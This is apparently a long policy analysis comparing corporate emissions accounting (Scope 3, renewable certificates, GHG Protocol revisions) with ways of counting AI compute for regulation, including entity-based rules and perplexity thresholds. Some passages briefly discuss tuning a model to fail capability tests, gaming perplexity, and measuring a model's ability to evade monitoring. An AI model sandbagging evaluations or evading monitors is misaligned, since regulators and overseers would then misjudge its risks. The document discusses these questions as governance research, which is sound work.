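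Eight of the fifteen Scope 3 categories are upstream: purchased goods and services, capital goods such as machinery, fuel and energy production not already covered by Scopes 1 and 2, inbound transport, waste, business travel, commuting, and assets the company leases from others. The seven downstream categories are outbound transport, further processing of the company's products, their use, their disposal, assets the company leases to others, franchises, and investments.

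Each category has a minimum boundary. For business travel, a company must count emissions from the fuel the aircraft burned but may leave out those from building the aircraft. For products, it must count emissions from the energy they consume directly over their expected life. A washing-machine maker must therefore include emissions from the electricity its customers use to run the machines for years, while a sock maker may leave out those from heating the water used to wash its socks.

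### How much the narrower accounts missed

Matthews, Weber and Hendrickson (2008), in *Estimating Carbon Footprints with Input-Output Models*, calculated how much of an industry's supply-chain emissions Scopes 1 and 2 would capture. They used a table of the US economy in 1997 that shows what each of 491 sectors bought from the others. The total production needed to deliver an output y is

x = (I + A + A² + A³ + …) y = (I − A)⁻¹ y

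where A holds the inputs each sector needs per dollar of output. The first term is the product itself, the second is what its direct suppliers make, the third is what their suppliers make, and so on. If every dollar of output needed 50 cents of inputs at each stage, the series would add up to two dollars of production. Multiplying each sector's production by its emissions per dollar gives the footprint of the whole chain.

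| US sector | Direct emissions | Purchased energy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power generation | 92% | 1% | 93% |
| Paint and coatings | 11% | 3% | 14% |
| Postal service | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Book publishers | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Average sector | 14% | 12% | 26% |

Scopes 1 and 2 captured about a quarter of total emissions in the average sector. Leaving out the rest can misdirect effort. The Postal Service, for example, was converting its vans to cleaner fuels, but eliminating the fleet's emissions would have cut its footprint by only about 10%, because it hired truckers and airlines to move so much of the mail. The figures describe whole sectors, not individual companies, and they count emissions only up to the factory gate, so they exclude those from customers using the product.

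In *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, Klaaßen and Stoll (2021) compared the 2019 public reports of 56 large technology companies, 22 in software and services and 34 in hardware, with the companies' answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data for investors. They looked for emissions that a company had disclosed to CDP but left out of its own report, categories that fell short of the minimum boundary, and categories missing altogether. Where a figure was missing or incomplete, they estimated it from the median of similar companies.

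The companies had reported 360 million tonnes in total, and the corrected figure was 751 million. The correction quadrupled the median company's footprint and increased one company's 185-fold. The omissions included some of the largest categories, with 43% of companies leaving out the use of their products and 30% leaving out the goods and services they bought.

The corrected total is probably somewhat high, because Klaaßen and Stoll treated a category as relevant unless the company said it had no such emissions, and they never revised a figure downwards. But part of the gap did not depend on modelling. Half the companies published a lower Scope 3 figure in their own reports than they gave CDP, and this difference accounted for 60% of the gap among the software companies.

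Compute reporting has a similar gap. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The emissions studies suggest that one of the largest categories may go unreported if reporting it is optional, though they can't show how much of the work in those experiments contributes to a model's capabilities.

Matthews and colleagues also warned against starting with a narrow boundary and widening it later, because companies would come to see the rules as constantly changing. This is a practical reason to count compute broadly now, while few companies have built systems around a narrow count.

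### The case against Scope 3

The deliberate overlap between companies' accounts multiplies in Scope 3, which includes the emissions of suppliers' suppliers. Matthews and colleagues asked whether Apple should be responsible for the electricity an aluminium producer buys far down an iPod's supply chain. They thought double counting would matter only once many more companies took part or regulation became comprehensive. Both conditions are now closer to being met. More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental data through CDP in 2025, and California is preparing to make companies report all three scopes, according to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026).

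Data quality is a bigger problem. The review *Scope 3* cites estimates that a company has about 3,000 suppliers for every billion dollars it spends, and that direct suppliers produce only a third of its supply-chain emissions. Many companies therefore multiply what they spend by an average emission factor. Suppose the factor for steel is 1.5 kilograms of CO2 per dollar. A company that buys $1 million of steel reports 1,500 tonnes. If it then pays 10% more for the same amount of cleaner steel, it reports 1,650 tonnes. The GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* points out that a company using this method can show lower emissions only by spending less.

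Companies also have a lot of freedom over what to include. The current standard requires them to account for everything but allows them to leave out activities if they disclose and justify the omission. Klaaßen and Stoll cite a finding that in 2017 only a quarter of the companies reporting Scope 3 figures to CDP covered every category they considered relevant.

All this makes it hard to compare companies. Even a single company can have two very different totals. *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains* (Mooldijk and Fraser, 2026) reports that Apple's manufacturing emissions for 2025 were 32 million tonnes when calculated from the average electricity mix on its suppliers' grids, and 8 million after crediting renewable power bought through contracts and certificates. Apple published both figures. Mooldijk and Fraser could not find a figure based on the grid average for Amazon,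 Google or Microsoft.

Defenders of Scope 3 can reply that its designers had a more modest purpose. The World Resources Institute's *Greenhouse Gas Protocol Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* says its main goal is to help companies find their greatest opportunities to cut emissions. A rough estimate may be enough to show a shoe company that its leather accounts for more emissions than its offices. The GHG Protocol's *Detailed Summary of Scope 3 Stakeholder Survey Responses* (2024) also reports that most of roughly 350 respondents were satisfied with the standard and wanted only minor updates, although many said its flexibility made comparison difficult or impossible. This defence doesn't help much with a compute threshold, because regulators have to compare every developer's figure with the same number.

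### Two ways to repair it

In *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025), Michael Gillenwater of the GHG Management Institute proposes replacing coverage of the whole value chain with a fixed boundary for each industry. The boundary should be wide enough to give a company a comparable total whether it outsources as much as possible or does everything itself. Activities that no company in the industry would sensibly take in-house could be left out, so a cotton farm would not count the gas used to heat water for washing socks. The boundary should also favour large sources, close physical connections and processes that companies can measure, and it could avoid double counting within an industry. Companies would report their efforts to cut emissions beyond the boundary in a separate statement.

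He would have industry associations, researchers and environmental groups draft these boundaries and let a standard-setter reject them. The obvious risk is that an industry drafts a boundary that suits it, as with the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna, two accounting scholars, proposed a different fix in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2021. Their E-liability system treats emissions like the cost of materials. Each company passes measured emissions on to its buyer, so each tonne is in only one account at a time. Suppose a mine emits 10 tonnes of CO2 producing ore and sells all of it to a steelworks, which emits another 90. The steelworks now has 100 tonnes on its books. If it sells half the steel to a carmaker, 50 tonnes move to the carmaker's books and 50 stay with the steelworks until it sells the rest. The carmaker gets a measured figure with the steel,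 so it doesn't have to guess how much the mine emitted.

E-liability would solve double counting and replace industry averages with measurements if suppliers took part. A high default figure for those that didn't would give them a reason to join. A company with thousands of products would still have to divide its emissions among them, and Matthews and colleagues predicted in 2008 that few firms would voluntarily take on a similar task. E-liability also leaves out emissions after the sale. The petrol a car burns never enters the carmaker's account, so the carmaker can't lower its total by designing a more efficient engine. That may be fair to the carmaker, but encouraging such designs is one of the best reasons for having Scope 3.

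### The current revision

The GHG Protocol is revising the standard less radically. *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), its progress report from March, describes a draft rule that would require companies to report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. In the working group, 87% of members supported the rule. A company would have to estimate its full total each year to show that it had left out no more than 5%, though it could use rough methods. The group also discussed whether a company that has already estimated an emission might as well report it.

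Other proposed changes would make weak figures easier to spot. Companies would separate the emissions they must report from optional ones, and sort their figures by the type of data behind them, although they may be able to mark some as "unclassified". A new sixteenth category, mostly optional, would cover activities that a company earns money from without buying, selling or owning them, such as deals it brokers. The draft deals with omissions much more directly than with double counting or poor supplier data.

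In July 2026 the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with the one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and consult the public on the merged version in the second quarter of 2027. Enviliance's *GHG Protocol and ISO to Integrate Corporate GHG Accounting Standards* gives 2028 as the planned date for the final version, seventeen years after the original Scope 3 standard. Casper and colleagues want AI regulators to revise their standards every few months. A regulator can move faster than an international partnership, but revisions that frequent would leave little time for consultation, which has taken up much of the Scope 3 revision.

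### What a whole-project count would inherit

Most of the work of building a leading AI model happens inside one company, on chips that it owns or rents. The developer can read its own logs instead of questioning thousands of suppliers, so compute accounting largely avoids the worst fault of Scope 3. Double counting does little harm to a compute account. A broad count also lets an auditor check for unreported compute, which a narrow one doesn't. If every operation must be assigned to a project, customer use or a stated exemption, the auditor can compare the sum with the total capacity of the company's chips and ask about the difference.

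A whole-project count does better on Gillenwater's test than Scope 3 does. Large AI developers generate data, train teacher models and run experiments in-house, so a count that includes these activities covers the developer's own work, whereas Scope 3 can have a cotton farmer reporting emissions from other people's laundry.

It is less clear what to count when developers buy from one another. Suppose two labs each train a student model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, using answers from a teacher that took 2 × 10^25 to train. Generating the answers takes another 10^24. One lab trained its own teacher, so it reports 2.5 × 10^25. The other bought the answers. Casper and colleagues would have it estimate the compute behind them, but they don't say whether to include the teacher's training. If it counts only the compute used to generate the answers, it reports 5 × 10^24 for an equally capable student, and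 a lab can avoid the EU threshold by outsourcing, which is the problem Scope 3 was meant to solve in emissions accounting.

As in E-liability, a seller could provide a certified compute figure with its model or data, and the buyer could add that figure to its own account. Unlike with emissions, though, the seller should not subtract the figure from its account, because it still has the model or data after the sale.

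The fault of emissions accounting that carries over most fully to compute is the reporter's freedom to draw the boundary, since somebody has to decide where a project begins and ends. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will remain a grey area and rely on the itemised report to expose doubtful choices. Those choices can determine whether a model crosses the EU threshold. Suppose a lab uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on research that benefits five models, each with a final run of 2 × 10^24. If the lab leaves the research out, each model's total is 2 × 10^24. If it divides the research equally, each total is 8 × 10^24, still below the threshold, and the lab could lower it further by releasing more models. If it counts the research in full for each model, each total is 3.2 × 10^25 and all five models cross the threshold. The full count is the hardest of the three to game, but under it even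 a large lab's small translation model could count as a systemic risk, because most of the compute counted for it would come from the lab's research programme.

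## The case for regulating by company or by capability

A lab that uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on research for five models has to decide how much of it to assign to each. If the law applied to the lab instead of its models, that decision would no longer determine whom the law covers. A law could also cover models based on what they can do instead of how much compute they used. Supporters of both ideas hope to make the dispute over counting compute matter less, but each idea creates its own boundary problems.

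### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

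Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that a compute rule raises too many questions. If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, does all its computation count as training? If a covered model discovers a better design, and its developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, is the new model covered too? They think such questions have many conceivable answers and that states may choose different ones, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Developers would have a reason to exploit the details, and regulators might respond with expensive audits that make nobody safer. A company's annual spending changes more slowly than training methods and is easier for legislators to follow.

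The rest of their case concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. It might also combine hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, into one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. US law largely regulates banks as firms because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve drugs individually, however, because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

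A company-wide rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report on all its models at regular intervals, and again whenever it makes a major decision likely to increase capability or risk, whatever it calls that decision.

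California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly regulate by company. They add a revenue test, which in California includes affiliates' revenue, but they keep a compute threshold, so regulators there still need a count. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a company is developing. A new lab that spends $2 billion of investors' money on training before it sells anything would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold but would not meet the revenue test.

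California uses company size in carbon regulation too. SB 253, a 2023 law, requires emissions reports from US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. A software company with $1.1 billion in revenue has to report its emissions, while a cement maker with $900 million doesn't, even though it emits much more. Spending on AI development is probably a better guide to AI risk than revenue is to emissions. But the size test in SB 253 only determines who reports, and the companies it covers still have to work out which emissions are theirs.

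### Which operations belong to a company

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2004 standard allows a company to count emissions by equity share or by control. Under equity share, the company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership. The control approach has two versions. Under financial control, the company counts all emissions from operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts all emissions from operations where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies.

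Suppose a refinery emits a million tonnes of CO2 a year. Company A owns 40% and has full authority over how the refinery operates. Company B owns 60% and has financial control.

| Approach | Tonnes company A reports | Tonnes company B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Financial control | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Operational control | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If both companies use the same approach, their figures add up to the refinery's emissions, but each company chooses its own approach. If A uses financial control and B uses operational control, neither reports any of the gas. If they make the opposite choices, they report two million tonnes between them. A company can also reduce its total by selling a polluting plant to someone who keeps running it.

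A spending trigger for AI raises the same problem. Suppose two companies develop a model together without setting up a separate business, and one pays $600 million a year and the other $900 million. If each counts only its own share, neither reaches the $1 billion trigger, but if the company directing the work counts the full cost, the law covers that company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to split their spending among several legal entities, and point out that the law already has remedies. Courts can disregard a subsidiary that exists only as a shield, and bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related companies. Labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators ask who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so attempts to evade the rule would be easy to spot.

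These remedies work better for shell companies than for two independent companies with honest reasons to work together, or for a cloud provider that owns a minority stake in a lab and supplies its chips. For joint projects, lawmakers could attribute the full cost to every partner that receives the finished model. As with compute, this double counting would do little harm.

Contractors are harder to classify. A lab that pays an outside firm to build training material would count the fee as its own spending. The outside firm might hold dangerous data or a capable model of its own and still be far below the threshold.

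Reported spending also depends on accounting choices. A lab that buys $3 billion of chips with a five-year life could count $3 billion in the first year or $600 million in each of the five, and only the first method puts it over the $1 billion threshold. A cloud company that trains on its own chips pays what they cost to buy and run, while a start-up renting the same chips also pays the owner's profit margin. Financial accounting has long-standing rules for such cases and auditors who know them, while compute accounting does not. The largest developers would exceed the threshold under any of these methods.

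Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that their rule would cover too few developers. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a small company could release such a model without meeting the spending test. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They argue that the biggest labs would still need rules of their own, which seems right. But a regulator worried about small developers would also need another trigger, probably one based on the models themselves.

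Company-level regulation has supporters in Washington. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, though someone would still have to define which companies count as frontier developers.

### The case that compute is a weakening proxy

The capability view starts from doubts about compute that predate today's reasoning models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. Newer models were already outperforming much larger, older ones, and developers could improve a model through better data, further training and tools without much more pre-training. She recommended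 adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Ball made a related argument that year in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups and other small developers. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare them, but small models also catch up with large ones as the technology improves. Eighteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original version on key benchmarks.

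California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have raised its compute threshold automatically as compute got cheaper. After amendment, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost condition put the effective threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26, and halving the price would have doubled it. The rising threshold would have kept small companies outside the law but made the catching-up problem worse.

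Writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI developed the objection in a 2025 essay. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which they believe was built on the earlier GPT-4o. The additional training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Yet o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%, partly because it also spends longer on each question. The writers expect that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

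The essay gives two other reasons for doubt. First, labs use compute in ways that many rules don't count, such as training the reward models that score a model's attempts. Second, as Ansari points out, a model's abilities also depend on its tools and running time. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a much better programmer by giving it access to external tools and databases.

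A broader count can capture training compute that would otherwise go uncounted, as the European Commission's rule partly does. But it can't show which FLOP added the most capability, or include tools added later.

According to Caputo (2025), regulators could get early warning by tracking the resources behind ever larger pre-training runs. They also lose some of that warning as developers find other ways to make models more capable.

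### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a direct measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability pᵢ, its average error over N tokens, called the loss, is

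L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Better models score lower.

Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. These limits are meant to pace development rather than trigger extra legal scrutiny, but a law could use the same measure. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the plan a week later, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that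 broke the rules.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a lab finds a better algorithm and trains a stronger model with the same number of FLOP, the compute total stays the same but the model's perplexity falls. A perplexity threshold therefore wouldn't need adjusting whenever training became more efficient. It would also make much of the dispute over what compute to count irrelevant, since a failed run or a synthetic dataset would matter only through its effect on the pretrained model.

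But loss at the end of pre-training doesn't capture capability gained later. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes his comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), includes another, more damaging comparison from Kaplan, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first, and a threshold based on pre-training compute could easily do the same.

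OpenAI's own figures show that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pre-training. Pre-training has improved quickly since then, so perplexity may track capability better now than it did in 2024 or 2025.

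Scores from different labs are also hard to compare. Labs split text into tokens differently, which changes the average error per token. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Competitors can't repeat that test without the code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that an outside body could solve this fairly easily with a shared test set.

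Larsen and colleagues consider gaming a harder problem. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any token containing that letter a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token in the test set would make the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle to judge an unusual way of splitting text or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Kaplan also thinks a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a third party applies it, because the labs could amend the standard as problems appear.

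Kaplan also worries that limiting only pre-training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what regulators care about, but much harder to measure than text prediction.

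### Why defenders keep compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, since Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter. Even the joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers grants that compute has the advantage of being roughly known before training. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may already have something dangerous on its computers. A lab can forecast a model's perplexity from scaling laws, but the forecast depends on how much compute the lab plans to use.

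Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after the governor of California questioned such thresholds in 2024, argues that a law based only on dangerous capabilities would require expensive tests of every new model. Large companies could afford these tests but many start-ups couldn't, and most of the models tested would be ones that nobody expects to be dangerous. Regulators therefore need an inexpensive way to choose which models to test. Transformer argues that other measures, such as the number of users, predict performance less well than compute does, and that many are known only after a model is released.

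Cost is a persuasive reason not to test every model, but it doesn't show that compute still identifies the right ones to test. Transformer assumed that dangerous abilities would appear first in the models with the most training compute, and o1 had already made that less certain. The article suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or adding a clause to cover any model as capable as those above the threshold. That clause would bring back some of the testing that the threshold was meant to avoid.

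Besides tuning a model to fail a capability test, developers can avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to investigate or disclose one. Regulators rely heavily on the labs' own research into what their models can do, so they could end up knowing less than they do now. With a compute or spending trigger, a lab has its legal duties before it runs the test, and a bad result doesn't change whether the law covers it.

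A capability trigger also needs a boundary around the system under test. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 10% chance of success at each attempt. With one attempt per task, it completes about 10% of them and the law does not apply. With ten independent attempts per task and a program that recognises success, the same model with unchanged parameters completes about 65% and the law applies.

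Giving the model a web browser or a code editor could change the result in the same way. The developer would prefer to test with few tools and a small running budget, while a determined attacker would use the best tools available and pay for many attempts. The regulator would therefore have to specify the tools and the budget, and update both as new tools appear and computation gets cheaper, so a model that passed the test could later fail it without any further training.

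## The case for publishing several figures and letting one trigger the law

Capability tests and compute totals both depend on where someone draws the boundary. Carbon reporting has a similar problem, and the GHG Management Institute concludes from it that no single emissions figure can serve every use. It proposes that companies publish separate statements for different purposes. Applied to compute, this would mean that one narrow figure determines whether the law covers a model, and the developer discloses wider figures alongside it.

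Publishing several compute figures and letting one trigger the law would give both sides of the boundary dispute some of what they want, by providing a trigger that is easy to check and a view of where the rest of the compute went. Only the narrow figure has to carry legal consequences, so the wider ones can be rough. Emissions accounting has required two figures for purchased electricity since 2015, long enough to see how companies use them.

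### Two totals for the same electricity

Every generator on a grid feeds the same wires, so nobody can trace the power a factory uses back to one power station. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol therefore has two methods for Scope 2, the emissions from purchased energy. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted to buy.

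Those contracts are often renewable energy certificates. David Patterson, a Google engineer, explains the system in a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. A registry creates one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity that a plant generates. A company can buy the certificate bundled with the electricity, or buy an unbundled certificate and get its electricity from somewhere else. Either way, each certificate lets it count one MWh of its own consumption as free of emissions. The certificate may come from a distant part of the same continent and a different time of year.

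Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 MWh a year, steadily, day and night, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. Its location-based total is 40,000 tonnes. The owner then buys certificates for 90,000 MWh of solar power. For the other 10,000 MWh, the owner uses a factor of, say, 0.5 tonnes per MWh, which is higher than the grid average because it excludes clean power that other customers have claimed. The market-based total is 5,000 tonnes. The owner has cut its reported emissions by seven-eighths, but the power stations that supply the data centre may be running exactly as before.

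Real gaps can be even larger. Patterson gives Microsoft's 2023 emissions as 8.1 million tonnes under the location-based method and 0.4 million under the market-based one. Unbundled certificates covered 53% of Microsoft's energy that year. Amazon's totals were 15.7 million and 2.8 million tonnes, respectively.

Companies were using certificates this way well before 2015, and critics were already calling it greenwashing. That year, the Protocol's Scope 2 Guidance endorsed the practice over objections from members of its working group. But it also required companies to report the location-based total, and to add the market-based total wherever contractual information exists, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Each total leaves out something important. A company that helps pay for a new wind farm barely changes its grid's average emissions,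 so it gets almost no credit under the location-based method. Under the market-based method, it can report zero emissions while coal plants still supply its power at night.

### Do certificates cut emissions?

In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2022), Bjørn and colleagues examined how much of companies' reported progress came from these certificates. They studied 115 companies with climate goals approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate targets against the Paris Agreement. With certificates included, the companies' Scope 2 emissions fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. Without them, emissions fell by only 10%. If the accounting rules stayed the same,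 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had pledged would not be real.

The 10% figure is based on the strong assumption that certificates don't reduce emissions. But the GHG Management Institute draws the same conclusion from the research on certificates that companies buy year by year without a long-term contract. A wind farm that would run anyway can sell its certificates cheaply, and the small extra income doesn't lead anyone to build another.

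Defenders of certificates reply that undemanding rules attract more buyers, who put more money into renewable energy, so grids get cleaner sooner (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board* minutes, 2026). Another defence doesn't depend on certificates making grids cleaner. One member of a working group said that Scope 2 totals reflect a customer's indirect responsibility for emissions (GHG Protocol, 2025). On this view, a company need not prove that its purchase caused new generation, but it also shouldn't use the figures to claim an effect on the outside world.

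The financing argument is strongest for long-term contracts. In a power purchase agreement, a company takes on some of the risk that electricity prices will fall. The developer can then raise money more cheaply, and may build a plant that it would otherwise have shelved. A one-off purchase of last spring's certificates from an old wind farm doesn't provide that security. The responsibility argument is coherent, but a company that has only moved emissions to other customers' accounts can't say that it reduced them, which is the claim companies most want to make.

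Matthew Brander, a co-author of the 2022 study, proposed two remedies through the University of Edinburgh Business School (2022). Standard-setters could stop counting certificates, or count only arrangements that drive new renewable generation. In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) recalculated the market-based emissions of 206 companies under three stricter rules. One limited how far away the plant could be, another its age, and the third required a power purchase agreement. Up to half of the companies would have fallen behind on their targets.

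### The fight over hourly matching

The Protocol began revising its guidance in 2022. Its proposal, put to the public in October 2025, kept both totals but tightened the rules for the market-based one. Large organisations would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and the electricity would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them.

In the example above, the solar farms generate almost nothing for about half the hours in a year. Even if they covered all of the data centre's electricity use during the other half, the owner could count at most 50,000 of its 90,000 certificates. Its market-based total would be at least 25,000 tonnes instead of 5,000.

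Google already aims to match its electricity use hourly, and Patterson recommends that the whole AI industry adopt the method. He cites several academic studies finding that local, hourly purchasing speeds up decarbonisation of the wider grid. By his figures, the change would raise Google's reported 2023 emissions per MWh from 135 kilograms to 212, compared with 366 under the location-based method. Some competitors' reported emissions could rise more, because Google doesn't use unbundled certificates. Google is now expanding its use of certificates that show the hour of generation, according to Stauffer (2026), in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

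Microsoft has announced it will stop buying unbundled certificates. According to Mooldijk and Fraser, its rules for suppliers allow on-site generation and long-term contracts with particular plants but don't yet require hourly matching. Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric warned the Protocol in a letter that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean energy.

Most respondents to the consultation also opposed the change. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 respondents on hourly matching, and 82% of the companies, gave it little or no support. Their main reasons, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, were fears that companies would buy less clean energy and that the data and audits would be a burden. Many also thought hourly matching should be optional. Non-profits and academics split about evenly. Companies,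 industry groups and consultants made up 62% of all respondents to the consultation, so the result mostly reflects the views of those who would have to prepare the figures.

In an informal poll in July 2026, a large majority of the Protocol's board backed developing two market-based metrics instead of one. The GHG Protocol minutes describe one metric for people who want purchases to match consumption in time and place and to finance new plants, and another for those who want annual matching and a large, open market. Each would permit different public claims. The board hasn't decided whether either should be compulsory. If both survive, a company could end up with three totals for the same electricity.

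The SBTi has separated disclosure from consequences more clearly. Its new standard requires large electricity users to report what share of their consumption they match hourly, but lets them choose whether to set targets on that basis. The disclosure could still have an effect. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that some of Britain's largest businesses may have to review the electricity deals they rely on.

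### Separate statements for separate purposes

The Protocol is also drafting a broader system, in which Scope 2's two totals would become part of a set of statements covering the whole company. The GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) considers four:

- A physical inventory would remain the foundation. It assigns emissions according to physical flows of goods and energy.
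- A market-based inventory would show the effect of contracts and certificates, including those for products such as green steel and aviation fuel.
- An impact statement would estimate how much an action changed global emissions, compared with a baseline in which the company did nothing.
- A set of other indicators would cover things that companies don't measure in tonnes, such as money contributed to climate projects.

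The impact statement would give companies credit for some projects that the inventories don't count. If a company paid for a solar farm in a coal-dependent region where it had no operations, its physical inventory wouldn't change, but its impact statement would include an estimate of the coal emissions the farm avoided. That estimate depends on what would have happened without the company's money, which nobody can observe. The working group is developing the market-based and impact statements and has paused work on the other indicators.

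The GHG Management Institute would take certificates out of the inventory. Analysts would estimate the emissions that a certificate market avoided in a year and divide that total among the certificate holders. If an hourly certificate market avoided a million tonnes, a company with 2% of the certificates would report 20,000 tonnes of avoided emissions in a separate statement, and its physical inventory would not change.

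Two features of the GHG Protocol's approach would suit compute reporting well. The Protocol tells companies that want to start early to report each category "without netting", so they can't subtract avoided emissions from physical ones. It also leaves regulators and target-setting bodies to decide which figures matter for their purposes.

### A sample compute disclosure

A compute disclosure could start from the itemised report that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors. The table below shows an example for the hypothetical model that earlier came to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's rule. In this example, the model also has a teacher model and many users.

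| Item | FLOP | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 threshold? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run: pre-training | 5.5 × 10^24 | Yes | 100 billion parameters, 9.2 trillion tokens |
| Final training run: fine-tuning, including the model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks | 3.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Hardware logs |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | Records of generation jobs |
| **Total that triggers the law** | **1.1 × 10^25** | | |
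| Training of the teacher model | 2 × 10^25 | No | Hardware logs; two other models used the same teacher |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 4 × 10^24 | No | Estimate, within 30% |
| Inference | 6 × 10^24 a month | No | Forecast of a trillion tokens a day |

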